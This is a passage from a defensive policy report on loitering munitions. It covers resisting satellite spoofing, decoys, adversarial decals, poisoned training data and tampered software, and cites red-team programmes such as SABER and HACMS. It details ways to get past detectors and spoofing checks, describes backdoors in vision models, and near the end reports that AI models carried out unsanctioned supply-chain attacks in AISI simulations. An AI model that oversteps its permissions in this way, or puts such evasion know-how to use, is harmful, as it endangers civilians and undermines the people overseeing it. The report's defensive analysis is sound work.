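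**Inertial navigation.** Accelerometers and gyroscopes measure the munition's own movement, and radio signals don't affect them, but the position calculated from their measurements drifts. A constant error *a* in measured acceleration produces a position error of about ½*at*² after *t* seconds. An error of only 0.001 metres per second squared puts the position off by about two metres after one minute and 180 metres after ten. Gyroscope errors add to this. Engineers usually correct the drift with satellite positions, so a false satellite signal can still corrupt the calculated position.

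**Terrain or image matching** can locate a munition by comparing the ground below with a stored map or picture, a method Russia's Geran drones reportedly use. A match gives a position on the earth rather than a distance from the last known point, so errors do not build up over the flight. The method works badly over water, in fog, or where snow or shelling has changed the ground. In farmland with many similar fields, it may also give a wrong position with high confidence.

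None of these defences is enough on its own for a two-hour flight, but they fail in different circumstances. An enemy's rebroadcast of Galileo's signals does not affect the accelerometers, and fog does not affect M-code. The design therefore needs a rule for comparing the sources and deciding when they disagree too much.

### Testing accumulated error

Suppose that, without spoofing, satellite and inertial positions differ by random amounts, with a standard deviation of 10 metres both east to west and north to south. At each check, the software squares the two differences, adds them and divides by the variance, 100 square metres. It flags any score above 9.21. If the errors follow a normal distribution, it will flag only 1% of checks made without spoofing.

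A discrepancy of 40 metres scores 40²/100 = 16, which is over the limit, while one of 15 metres scores 15²/100 = 2.25 and passes. Any discrepancy below about 30 metres will pass, so false signals that move the position gradually can stay below the limit at every check.

Ten independent discrepancies of 15 metres in the same direction are much more suspicious than one. Random errors tend to cancel when the software averages them, so the standard deviation of the average falls to 10/√10, or about 3.2 metres. The average discrepancy is still 15 metres, which scores 22.5. But the engineers must combine the ten readings before they score them. *Carrier-phase and IMU based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Ground Vehicles* (2022) describes both this method and one that scores each reading before combining the scores. For ten readings of 15 metres, the second method gives the same total but uses a different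 limit.

| Test | Score | Limit for 1% false alarms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One discrepancy of 40 m | 16 | 9.21 | Flagged |
| One discrepancy of 15 m | 2.25 | 9.21 | Passes |
| Ten of 15 m in one direction, averaged and then scored | 22.5 | 9.21 | Flagged |
| Ten of 15 m, scored separately and then added | 22.5 | 37.57 | Passes |

Adding the scores discards the direction of the errors, which was the best evidence that something was wrong. A requirement that the munition "check its sensors for consistency" would allow either method, as well as a test of one reading at a time. The design must test accumulated error in a way that preserves its direction.

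The test for false satellite signals also needs a reference that the satellite data have not already changed. If the software accepts each 15-metre discrepancy as a correction to the inertial position, ten checks can shift the munition's estimated position by 150 metres without triggering an alarm. The software should therefore keep a separate inertial estimate that satellite readings do not correct during the test.

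The calculation assumes that the ten errors are independent, but in flight they often are not. A reflection from a hillside may distort several readings in a row, which together then give little more information than one reading. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026), a survey of detection methods, notes that the differences between inertial and satellite measurements also grow when signals are weak or reflect off surfaces. Before they can set the limit, engineers have to measure how long such errors last over the kind of ground where the army will use the munition.

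With a 1% false alarm rate and one check a second, a two-hour flight would produce about 72 false alarms in 7,200 checks. To limit false alarms to one flight in 100, the limit for each check would have to rise to about 27, and the 40-metre discrepancy would then go undetected. Averaging over a longer period recovers the lost sensitivity. Over 60 independent checks, a steady discrepancy of seven metres scores 29, which is above the higher limit.

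Such a test takes time to detect spoofing. *Carrier-phase and IMU based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Ground Vehicles* reviews an earlier test that took 15 seconds to detect a position drifting at five metres a second, by which time the error was 75 metres. That is a small error in a valley five kilometres wide, but it could put the munition on the wrong side of a street. The sponsor should state the largest undetected error that the army can accept, and the engineers can then choose the period and the limit. *Single-Satellite-Based Geolocation of Broadcast GNSS Spoofers from Low Earth Orbit* (2025) describes a similar test for time that adds up unexpected changes in the receiver's clock. It assumes a stationary receiver, so engineers would have to adapt it for a munition in flight.

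### What the munition must do when its position is unreliable

Shepard and colleagues recommended that drones combine spoofing detection with a way of navigating without GPS. They proposed classing a navigation system as spoof-resistant if it withstood or detected each of four standard attacks in a laboratory. Their rule would have applied only to civilian drones over 18 pounds (about eight kilograms), so it would not have covered the drone they had tested. A ministry that copied this threshold would exempt many small munitions.

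Detecting false signals must also change what a weapon may attack. When the signals fail the test, the munition should stop using satellite positions and discard the corrections it made during the test period, since those may be false too. It can continue on inertial navigation or terrain matching while continually estimating how far off its position could be. The boundary of the permitted area should move inward by that distance. If the error could be one kilometre, only the middle three kilometres of the five-kilometre valley remain open to attack. If it could be two and a half kilometres, no permitted area remains and the munition must not begin an attack. The rule has to apply to the target's position as well as the munition's, because the munition may be inside the boundary while its target is outside.

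If the link works, the munition should alert the operator, who may recognise a river or a road junction on the camera picture. The operator's own display is a poor check if it depends on the same satellites, and a paper map may be more useful. A former head of UK Space Command told a parliamentary hearing that 3,000 systems in an army brigade rely on space, according to The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026).

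If a munition has neither a link nor a reliable position, it cannot safely respond to lost contact by flying to an empty area or returning to base, as the drone in the Iranian engineer's story was trying to do. Its remaining option is to stop selecting targets, make the warhead safe, and end the flight when the independent timer runs out. It should not resume attacks merely because the satellite signals look normal again. A receiver that has lost the true signals searches for replacements, and the strongest ones it finds may be false. The munition should first confirm its position from a source that the interfering transmitter could not have affected, such as a terrain match or the operator.

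As the sponsor will object, an enemy could then stop an attack with false signals alone. But the enemy would have to keep sending them until the estimated position error was too large to confirm that the munition was inside the permitted area, and better inertial sensors or a good terrain map would lengthen that time. The requirement can turn the American directive's rule about keeping within the commander's intended area into a measurable limit, for example a position error below 500 metres for 20 minutes without satellites. The captain needs the same limit before launch, because it determines how close to a town the edge of the permitted area can safely be.

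## Protecting target recognition against deception and tampered data

The loitering munition can stay inside its permitted valley and still attack the wrong object there. False input can enter at four points on the way to an attack:

- The scene: an enemy hides a radar vehicle under a net, or puts up a dummy.
- The sensor: a transmitter on an empty hillside imitates the pulses of an enemy radar.
- The finished software: a calculated pattern on a vehicle produces a wrong score, although the camera picture is sharp and accurate.
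- The training data: someone alters images or their labels years before the launch.

Evasion is an attack on finished software, and poisoning is an attack on its training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, includes both. According to a summary in the OECD's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), the taxonomy covers when in the life cycle an attack happens and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

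A security requirement could use the same headings to describe the enemy's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The enemy's goal may be to hide its radar vehicles or to provoke a strike on a hospital. Its capabilities may include painting vehicles, building dummies and bribing a subcontractor who labels images. It may also know the software in detail from a captured munition.

### Decoys, false returns and disguise

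The law of armed conflict permits camouflage and decoys as ruses of war, so a designer has to treat them as normal conditions. On the munition's strict setting, the software selected 16 of 20 radar vehicles and about one other object. If the enemy adds 40 dummies that match the target profile as often as the real vehicles do, the software will select 32 of them, and about two thirds of all strikes will hit dummies. In open country this mainly wastes munitions, but near a village it also puts civilians at risk for no military gain.

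Transmitting a false signal can be cheaper than building a dummy. The munition's receiver only picks up signals, so a transmitter that sends them with the right timing can produce a match where there is no vehicle. Other weapons send out radar pulses and measure the echoes. An enemy device can return a delayed copy of the pulse, which makes an object appear in the wrong place.

Disguise works in the opposite direction, and researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, have measured its effect. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. They tested it on 303 photographs of seven of these types under branches, nets or multi-spectral covers, which are meant to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor. The detector's mean average precision,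 a score out of 100 for how well it finds, locates and identifies the type of each vehicle, fell from 86.6 for uncovered vehicles to 56.8 for camouflaged ones.

The vehicles mostly stayed in plain view, and the hard part was telling similar types apart. The seven types included the Russian T-90 and German Leopard 2 tanks. An army that fights against one and alongside the other could lose its own crews to a misidentification.

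Stein and colleagues then used image-editing software to add artificial camouflage to the training photographs. The best version raised the score to 69.9, recovering 44% of the loss without reducing the score for uncovered vehicles. Crude black bars across the pictures raised it to 62.6. The software did not imitate multi-spectral covers well until the team adapted it with real examples. The version that did best on those covers scored 79.8 for them but only 64.9 for camouflage overall, so preparing for one disguise can reduce performance against another.

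These were close-up photographs taken from the ground, and the team used only one type of detector. The figures therefore don't transfer directly to a munition that views a vehicle from above.

Camouflage also endangers civilians indirectly. A sponsor whose munitions keep missing camouflaged vehicles will want a wider target profile or a lower threshold, and both lead to more wrong strikes. The officers who signed for the profile and the threshold need to approve any such change, even if the engineers describe it as routine tuning.

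### Patterns made to mislead trained software

Someone with access to a trained model can search computationally for a pattern that changes the model's output. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, tested whether such patterns, printed and stuck on top of vehicles, could hide the vehicles from an aerial camera. They did most of the work in a simulator, with 2,534 views of three vehicles that they had not used to calculate the patterns.

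The patterns hardly affected detectors, which draw a box around each vehicle. The four detectors missed between 2.9% and 6.8% of the vehicles they otherwise found, but decals of the same size without the calculated content also made them miss between 1.1% and 4.9%. The calculated content added at most 2.6 percentage points. Without this comparison, researchers can mistake the effect of covering part of a vehicle for the effect of the calculated pattern.

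Segmentation models, which mark every pixel that belongs to a vehicle, were more vulnerable. Against one of them, in views from nearly overhead, the attack succeeded in 69.1% of cases at altitudes of 19 to 30 metres, but in only 3.6% at 50 to 63 metres. A munition might therefore recognise a vehicle during its search and lose it during the dive, so the requirement should state what happens then.

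The team also photographed two die-cast model vehicles with and without printed decals, at distances that corresponded to the simulated altitudes. All 21 attempts within the simulated range failed. If the true success rate is p, the chance of 21 failures in a row is (1 − p)^21, which falls to 5% when p is 13.3%. The trial therefore could not exclude the 12.1% success rate that the simulation had given for views from nearly overhead. The upper limit is probably higher than 13.3%, because the 21 pairs of photographs came from only seven poses. For seven independent failures, the same calculation gives a limit of about 35%.

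In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du and colleagues (2021) put printed patterns on or around three real cars and filmed them from above. The detector's average score for a car fell by between a quarter and four fifths. In their digital tests, random patterns also cut scores by 22% to 51%, so any pattern would probably have produced part of the outdoor effect. A lower score also causes the detector to miss a car only if it falls below the detection threshold.

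The two teams had different aims, which may explain much of the difference. Du and colleagues calculated their patterns for a particular street and car park and then filmed there. Shrestha and colleagues wanted one design to work on every vehicle, from many heights and angles. Their printable pattern calculated for a single picture removed 26.2% of the vehicle's pixels outside the area it covered, compared with 3.0% for a printable pattern that had to work on all vehicles.

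A predictable weapon is easier to deceive, because an enemy who knows its height and angle of approach can prepare for that view. In the simulation, the patterns' success rate against one segmentation model fell from 28.9% within ten degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees. Viewing the target again from another direction might therefore defeat many patterns, but it would use flying time and expose the weapon to more enemy fire.

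### Tampered training data

Evasion patterns that hide vehicles make a weapon miss real targets. Poisoned training data can instead make it target the wrong objects, as another TNO team found when it attacked its own detector. For *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) collected 1,456 images of civilian cars, military trucks and military tanks. They added a small pattern to some of the training images and changed the labels in those images to "military truck". The attack would succeed fully if the trained detector then called any object a military truck whenever the pattern appeared.

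The table gives the results for the newer of the two detectors tested. The last column shows its F1 score on images without the pattern. The F1 score combines missed and false identifications.

| Training images altered | Highest success rate of the attack | F1 score on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 94.9% |
| 20% | 10.0% | 87.9% to 92.2% |
| 30% | 39.4% | 79.9% to 86.1% |
| 40% | 49.5% | 64.6% to 76.7% |

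An enemy would have to alter a large share of the data for a modest effect, and with 40% altered, the detector became so poor that ordinary tests would expose the problem. The pattern may have contributed little. The detectors often mistook objects for trucks about as frequently, or more so, when the pattern was absent, which suggests that the false labels caused most of the errors. People in civilian cars would still be at risk, since a detector of this kind could misidentify their cars without any pattern in view.

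A model with a well-made backdoor can classify clean images just as a normal model does and go wrong only when a trigger appears (*DeBackdoor*, 2025), so tests on clean images would not reveal the backdoor. Researchers have also used physical objects, including a T-shirt, as triggers for object detectors, but *CIS-BA* (2025) considers the field to be at an early stage. Liezenga and colleagues warn that subtler methods, which require altering far less data, already work against simpler image classifiers and could do much more harm if adapted to detectors.

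All of TNO's poisoning tests were digital, and most of the images showed vehicles from the ground. The team did not test whether a printed trigger in a real field would have the same effect.

### SABER and the missing battlefield evidence

According to *SABER*, from the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, and the security risks of battlefield systems that use AI "remain largely unknown". This suggests that we don't yet know whether such weapons are safe or easy to fool.

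The SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) aims to build a model red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find weaknesses. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a 24-month programme with four stages, in which teams attack autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft in realistic exercises. The department could deploy the systems under test within one to three years. Full proposals were due in May 2025, so the work would probably run into 2027.

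Nathaniel Bastian, the army officer who manages SABER, is particularly interested in how an enemy could combine attacks. For the loitering munition, jamming could cut off the operator, false satellite signals could move the search area, and a transmitter could then supply a target. Testing each safeguard alone would miss that sequence. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the programme also accepts tampering with the computer environment in which a model runs as a valid attack. SABER focuses on software that classifies or controls, not on language models, which makes it suited to questions of target recognition.

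### Defences and what they cost

In adversarial training, engineers generate misleading patterns and teach the model to give the right answer anyway. This usually takes extra computing time and sacrifices some accuracy on ordinary images, and it works best against the kinds of pattern the engineers thought of. The artificial camouflage that Stein and colleagues used is a similar but milder method. It did not measurably reduce accuracy on uncovered vehicles, but it recovered less than half of the accuracy lost on covered ones. A contractor's certificate should therefore list the disguises and patterns used in training, with the error rates for ordinary and misleading input side by side.

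Agreement between sensors is more useful against an enemy who can deceive only one of them. Suppose that the radar receiver and the infrared camera each accept 90% of radar vehicles and 5% of other objects, and that their errors are independent. Among 20 radar vehicles and 980 other objects, the rule for combining the two sensors gives the following results.

| Rule | Radar vehicles selected | Other objects selected | A bus with a false transmitter beside it |
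|---|---|---|---|
| Radar receiver alone | 18 | 49 | Selected |
| Both sensors must match | about 16 | about 2 | Spared, unless it also passes the camera's test |
| Either sensor may match | about 20 | about 96 | Selected |

Requiring both sensors to match means missing about two more real targets, but it removes nearly all the wrong selections. Wording such as "uses two sensors" would also permit an attack when only one sensor matches. It would even permit software that averages the two scores, so a very strong radar match could outweigh a camera picture of a bus. The requirement should specify that either sensor alone can block an attack.

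The real benefit will be smaller than in the table, because errors are rarely independent. A television van, with its mast and warm generator, might pass both tests by accident. An enemy can also put a heater and a transmitter in the same dummy.

Another defence is to recognise unfamiliar input and refuse to classify it. TNO's AutoDetect, which looks for suspicious patterns in training images, shows how this can work. It learns to compress and rebuild ordinary pictures. It rebuilds strange patterns badly, so it flags an image as suspect when an area has a large error. On the military images, a randomly chosen poisoned picture had a 94% chance of being rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one.

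AutoDetect could barely distinguish small patterns from ordinary content. Liezenga and colleagues doubt whether such small patterns matter, but in their tests with 30% poisoning, the smallest pattern had the highest success rate. Three methods borrowed from factory inspection did no better than chance on a large set of everyday photographs, probably because outdoor scenes vary far more than products on a conveyor belt. A designer should be wary of a supplier who promises to detect "anomalies" based on results from another field. A munition that rejects unfamiliar input in flight will also fail to attack any radar vehicle covered with a new kind of net.

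Controlling the origin of data means recording where each image came from, who labelled it and whether anyone changed it afterwards. Liezenga and colleagues say that military developers increasingly rely on public image collections and ready-made models, because building their own takes too long or is impossible. The earliest part of the record will be missing for these collections and models.

Checking a random sample of labels by hand catches crude poisoning with little effort. If 20% of the labels are false, a sample of 30 will almost certainly include at least one of them. If only 0.1% are false, an inspector must check about 3,000 images to have a 95% chance of finding one. Even perfect records would not help if the enemy staged the scene. It could paint the same mark on every radar vehicle that the army is likely to film, and later paint the mark on ordinary lorries. The images and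 labels would all be genuine, but the model could still learn to identify radar vehicles partly by the mark.

Refusing to engage when the score is low protects people only from doubtful matches. The score measures how closely an object resembles the training data, not the chance that it is a lawful target, and a good dummy can score very highly. Low scores can still be informative. Shrestha and colleagues show examples of successful attacks on one detector in which the patterns lowered scores from 0.57–0.90 to 0.42–0.49, just under the cut-off. A munition could be designed to examine an object again after such a score, but the score should never permit an attack.

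### Why attacking a protected object needs the stricter limit

Each of these defences reduces one kind of error but increases another. If a deceived munition spares a radar vehicle, the army can send another munition or change its plan, but it cannot undo the harm if the munition hits a bus. The law also treats these errors differently, because it forbids making civilians the object of attack but does not require anyone to destroy every military target.

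The programme's incentives are another reason to set a stricter limit on wrong strikes. The sponsor will notice missed targets in test results and lost aircraft, and will press the contractor to reduce them. It has less reason to press for fewer wrong strikes, because nobody in the ministry is on the bus that might be hit. The munition's original requirement set no limit on false alarms, and that omission is easy to repeat in requirements for resisting deception.

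Sparing radars endangers aircrews, and a commander whose precise munitions keep aborting attacks may turn to artillery, which could kill more civilians. These risks are good reasons to measure both errors and improve the sensors, but they do not justify letting a deceived weapon attack, because the commander who chooses artillery still has to judge that attack and can decide against it.

The preference can become a design rule that testers can check: false input to one sensor may prevent an attack but must never be enough to cause one. Under this rule, an enemy can save a radar vehicle by fooling either the receiver or the camera. A sponsor who finds that unacceptable should have to say so in writing and estimate how many more wrong strikes a weaker rule would cause.

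### What a human approver can add

Many governments would counter deception by having a person approve each attack. How much this helps depends on what the person can see. To cancel 80% of the wrong selections, as in the earlier calculation, an operator needs a clear camera picture. If the screen shows only a symbol marked "radar vehicle", the operator has only the software's classification to go on and may cancel very few.

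A camera picture helps an operator detect some deceptions but not others. Liezenga and colleagues note that people easily spot patterns designed to mislead software, so an operator who sees a bus with a strange square on its roof can still recognise it as a bus. A convincing dummy may deceive both the operator and the software, because they work from the same picture. If a false transmitter is behind a farmhouse, the picture may show only a roof. The operator then has to trust the radar reading or cancel the attack without being able to say why.

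Human approval can make matters worse if it is based on data from a deceived sensor. The log will show that an officer confirmed the target, which suggests two independent judgements when there was only one source. The official who sets the threshold may also accept a looser one because of the officer's approval.

Protection requires information that the same deception could not have affected, such as a picture from another drone, a report from a soldier who can see the vehicle, or a list of hospitals and schools drawn up before the mission. The operator also needs enough time to consult it, and the last ten seconds of a dive are too short. The design record should therefore name the independent source available for each planned use. If there is none, the ministry should count the attack as unsupervised, as it would under jamming.

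## Protecting software, suppliers and updates

The munition relies on software alone to let either sensor block an attack and to shrink the permitted area when satellite positions become unreliable. Anyone who replaces that software can remove both safeguards without tampering with a sensor or a radio. The army therefore has to know that each munition runs the programs army officials approved, even after ten updates and with parts from a dozen firms.

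### From the chip to the target profile

When a munition with verified start-up powers on, its processor first runs a short program that the chip's maker stored permanently, along with a public key. This program calculates the next program's hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the file. It then checks that the holder of the matching private key signed that hash. If the signature is valid, the next program runs and checks the operating system in the same way, and the operating system checks the flight, radio and targeting software. If any check fails, the munition does not launch and its warhead stays unarmed.

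Each check relies on the one before it, so an intruder who could rewrite the first program could approve everything that follows. Storing that program permanently on the chip prevents this, but then nobody can correct a mistake in it without replacing the chip. Designers should therefore keep the program very short.

The checks also have to cover data. Without changing the targeting program, an intruder could make the munition attack different objects by lowering the threshold or widening the frequency range in the target profile. The officials who already sign for decisions at the design stage can also sign the data that records them, and the captain can add a signature for each launch.

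| What the munition checks | Who would hold the signing key | What the signature would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system, flight and radio software | The ministry's chief engineer | The ministry has accepted this version |
| Target profile | Targeting officer | These are the features the lawyer and the officer examined |
| Trained model and threshold | Senior officer of the sponsoring service | The service accepts these error rates |
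| Mission parameters | The captain | This area and duration apply to this launch |

The contractor would also sign the first three kinds of file to show where they came from. The munition would require both signatures, so a thief with only the contractor's key could not release software.

A senior officer can tie a written approval to the weapon itself by signing the hash of the file that contains the approved strict setting. If an engineer later substitutes the loose setting, the file's hash will no longer match the signed one and the munition will not launch.

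Signing software updates works only if an officer personally signs each version. If a server signs every new version automatically, an intruder on that server can obtain a valid signature for any software, and the signature will show an approval the officer never gave. The signing key should be kept in a separate device that two people must unlock. The testers should record the hash of the version they examined, so that the officer can compare it with the hash of the version awaiting signature.

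### Updates that nobody can reverse

A munition can check an update in the same way, but old versions still carry valid signatures. If version 4 corrected a flaw in the radio software, an enemy agent in a depot could reinstall version 3 and bring the flaw back. To prevent this, designers give the chip a counter that can only go up, and the munition rejects any version numbered below the counter.

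The counter also prevents technicians from reinstalling version 4 if version 5 turns out to mistake buses for radar vehicles. Engineers instead have to reissue the old program as version 6 with new signatures, and the ministry should rehearse this in peacetime. The munition should raise its counter only after the new version has started successfully. Otherwise, a failed update could leave it with no software it is allowed to run.

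Some updates need much more scrutiny than others. A retrained model has to go back to the senior officer for a new decision on the threshold. A fix for the radio software should reach the troops within days, because the enemy may already know about the flaw. But the chief engineer can approve it that quickly only if a barrier prevents the radio software from affecting the targeting software.

### HACMS: a drone and a helicopter under attack

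DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) is the main experiment on such barriers. Its researchers used formal methods, mathematical proofs (usually checked by computer) that a program meets its specification. The air team's project ran from August 2012 to April 2017, according to Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017). The team worked on a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot.

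*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes assessments by an unusually well-informed red team. These professional hackers had the design documents, all the source code and six weeks for each assessment. They had no physical access to the vehicles, and the programme assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

| Test | What the attackers could use | Result |
|---|---|---|
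| Original vehicles | Documents and source code | They took over the quadcopter in flight and broke into the Little Bird |
| Quadcopter after phase 1 | The same, by radio only | They found no way in |
| Both vehicles after phase 2 | The same, plus full control of the software around the camera | They could not leave that compartment or disturb the flight |
| Little Bird in flight, February 2017 | An infected maintenance device, and camera software that gave false directions | The infection stayed in the data logger, and the helicopter stayed in its permitted area |

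Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the original Little Bird lasted less than an hour under attack because of configuration and memory faults involving third-party components. Boeing's engineers had been confident that it was immune to such attacks, according to DARPA's *HACMS*.

The barrier in the later tests was seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls what memory each program can use and which programs can communicate. seL4's developers proved that its roughly 10,000 lines of code do what the specification requires and that it keeps compartments separate. The air team put the radio and command software in one compartment and the camera software, running on ordinary Linux, in another. When the red team attacked the quadcopter from the camera compartment during a flight,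 it destroyed the camera software, but the aircraft kept flying.

Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) reports that, without the barrier, a memory flaw in the camera software gave the hackers access to the drone's encryption keys. They overwrote the keys and replaced the drone's ground station with their own. A flaw in any program that can reach the keys protecting a captain's abort order could therefore expose those keys to attack.

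The team also proved that the quadcopter discards every message that is malformed or lacks authentication, and that every valid message it receives eventually reaches the motor controller. A munition needs both properties, because its crew must be able to stop it and to prevent outsiders from controlling it. The team verified part of a chain of command on the Little Bird helicopter. The helicopter's communication standard requires a ground station to have a higher level of authority to change the route than to steer the camera. Cofer and colleagues used a software model to check that the helicopter would not act on messages from a station with too little authority.

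The accounts of the flight tests differ. DARPA writes that the red team attacked the Little Bird with two test pilots on board, and that the programme was confident enough to risk their lives. Rockwell Collins describes one safety pilot and two planned attacks in the final demonstration. The first was meant to disable the camera, and Boeing itself simulated the second. The six-week assessments are better evidence, because the hackers could choose their own methods. Gernot (2021) wrote on the seL4 mailing list that a public attempt to hack the quadcopter at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2021 also failed. He does not say how many people tried or for how long, so his notice adds little evidence.

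### What the proofs leave uncovered

The red team found no exploitable flaws in the parts of the two aircraft that the researchers had rebuilt. But the proofs did not cover attacks that exploit hardware faults, or most of the tool that assembled the final software. The Little Bird's flight computer kept a commercial operating system that had no such proofs, which the researchers accepted because the computer had no direct contact with the outside world. Drivers, the programs that operate individual devices, caused the most trouble. One faulty driver made the quadcopter fail under full load, and the engineers corrected it only two weeks before a demonstration.

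Several of the gaps concern command. Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised user may give any order, including one that destroys the aircraft, and they saw no easy remedy if an attacker takes over that user's identity. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) notes that the message guarantee protects only against malformed messages. The proofs therefore do not protect against orders from an intruder at the captain's control station.

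False data can also defeat software that works as proved. A verified program on the Little Bird helicopter checked the aircraft's position and speed against a boundary and made the aircraft circle if it was about to cross that boundary. The program would have enforced the wrong boundary if it had received a false satellite position, as the munition would in its valley.

Target recognition is even harder to prove correct, because a proof needs an exact specification and nobody can write one for "radar vehicle". The engineers could still prove useful properties of the software around the trained model, for example that the warhead never arms unless both sensors match, whatever scores the model produces.

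Such proofs take a lot of work. The seL4 team spent two person-years designing and writing the kernel and eleven proving it correct, and the proof is about 48 times as long as the code. Fisher and colleagues consider full verification of all software well beyond current capabilities and recommend choosing the most important parts to verify. In the munition, these would be the programs that check orders, enforce the limits on area and time, and arm the warhead. Fisher and colleagues also found that writing a program and its proof together is easier than proving existing code correct, so a ministry that wants this protection should ask for it in the original requirement.

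### Parts, models and code from outside

A component list names every part and program in a weapon, with its version and origin. When someone discovers a flaw in a widely used program, the ministry can find out the same day which of its weapons use that program, without having to ask each contractor. But the list doesn't show whether a part has undocumented functions.

In a chapter of the FUNAG seminar volume, Roberto Gallo and Thiago Carneiro argue that a foreign supplier has good reason to hide an off-switch in a weapon it sells, since the buyer may one day be an enemy. The switch could be in one electronic component among thousands, without the weapon's manufacturer knowing. In an autonomous weapon, they say, the same hidden access could redirect an attack against the owner's own side. They cite private statistics according to which about half of the US Defense Department's suppliers had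 already had trouble with tampering in 2015, but do not explain the method behind the figure. Gallo runs a security company and headed Brazil's defence industry association, and the chapter recommends building up national industry, but the incentive they describe is real. Buying from a domestic firm would reduce that incentive, though the firm may use foreign chips.

Limiting the harm a bad part can do is often more practical than proving that every part is good. In the February 2017 flight, the camera software directed the Little Bird towards a point outside its permitted area, as a dishonest supplier might have arranged, and the boundary program overruled it. Such a barrier is less useful when the munition depends on what the part supplies. A tampered camera could show a radar vehicle where there is a bus, and the targeting software would have to use that picture. The army already requires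 two sensors to agree, so it should buy them from different suppliers and have different teams write the software that interprets them, so that one dishonest firm can't falsify both readings.

Commercial AI models are harder to inspect than ordinary source code because they consist of millions or billions of numbers whose individual meaning is usually obscure. The supplier may also refuse to disclose the training data, which someone may have poisoned. A signed hash confirms only that the model in the munition is the one the testers examined, but it does stop the supplier from changing the model remotely after approval.

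Anyone can download an open-weight model, and the supplier then has no control over it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists among the benefits of these models that providers cannot change or withdraw one already in use. A serious drawback for weapons is that the enemy can download the same model and search it for weaknesses before the war starts.

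If an engineer accepts 5,000 lines of AI-generated code in an afternoon, the contractor may certify code that nobody has understood. One remedy is to require a named engineer to approve each change and take responsibility for it as if they had written it. AI tools may also do things nobody asked for. AISI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In October it examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued such an attack during an incident at AISI. An AI tool should therefore never have access to the signing keys or be able to alter the system that builds the final program.

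AI might also make formal proofs easier to produce, which would remove one of the main obstacles to their use. A proof-checking program accepts a valid proof whether a person or a machine wrote it. People would still have to write the specification, or at least understand it well enough to sign for it.

### When the enemy has the weapon

HACMS excluded physical attacks partly because a remote attack can reach many vehicles at once, while a physical attack takes more resources per vehicle. This reasoning is weaker for loitering munitions, because every launch sends one towards the enemy, and what the enemy learns from taking apart a single dud may apply to the whole batch.

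Tamper resistance means making a device hard to open, read or alter, and designers have to decide what it should protect. Giving each munition its own keys limits the damage if one key is stolen, but all 300 munitions in a batch share the same trained model and target profile. An enemy who extracts these can test nets and dummies against the real software until one works. Encrypted storage and the self-erasing chip that guards the keys can delay the extraction, but a well-equipped state may eventually succeed. The design record should therefore list what an enemy would gain from a complete copy, and no limit that protects civilians should depend on keeping the software secret.

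Principle (f) asks states to consider the risk that terrorist groups acquire these weapons. Such a group is more likely to want to launch a captured munition than to study it, and can do so if the munition works for anyone who starts it. If the warhead arms only with mission parameters signed for that launch, the group also needs a signing key. Verified start-up then prevents the group from loading software that skips this check. Depots still need guards, because the group could remove the explosive and use it in a bomb. Self-erasure also carries a risk, because a rough journey by lorry might trigger it and leave a unit without working munitions.

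An exporting country can keep the keys needed to sign launches or renew approvals for the munitions it sells. It can then disable any that the buyer loses or passes on to a militia, which helps against proliferation. But this is also the off-switch that Gallo and Carneiro fear, and it would put a foreign government at the top of the buyer's chain of command. If the buyer holds all the keys, its officers have full command, but nothing in the munition prevents them from giving a militia the keys along with the weapons.

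The best compromise is probably for the buyer to control launches and aborts, while the exporter signs only updates to the basic software. The contract should disclose this arrangement, and the munition should keep working if no update arrives. The exporter would lose the power to disable a diverted weapon, but the buyer would know about the restriction and could plan around it. Brazil's 2020 proposal for sharing national practices also covered proliferation and acquisition by terrorists, but it did not address who should hold the keys.

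### Requirements that age

A munition may stay in service for decades, and the people attacking its software now have tools that improve every few months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) measures this improvement by how long human experts would need for the tasks that AI models complete with 80% reliability. The tasks involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in test systems. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this task length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, which means a nearly sixfold increase in a year instead of a threefold one. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted.

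The estimate is uncertain at the top of the range. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models solve nearly all of them, so AISI cannot determine the models' limit. It also gave the models a fairly small amount of computing power, so its results understate what they can do. On the other hand, its simulated company networks had no active defenders.

Irregular's later report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), covers 226 challenges involving real, current software and hardware, with no flaws planted for the model to find. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the hard challenges, the success rate rose from 17% for Sol to 39% for Astra, but neither model solved any in the most difficult class, and the attacks did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Irregular is a commercial tester and did this work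 with OpenAI.

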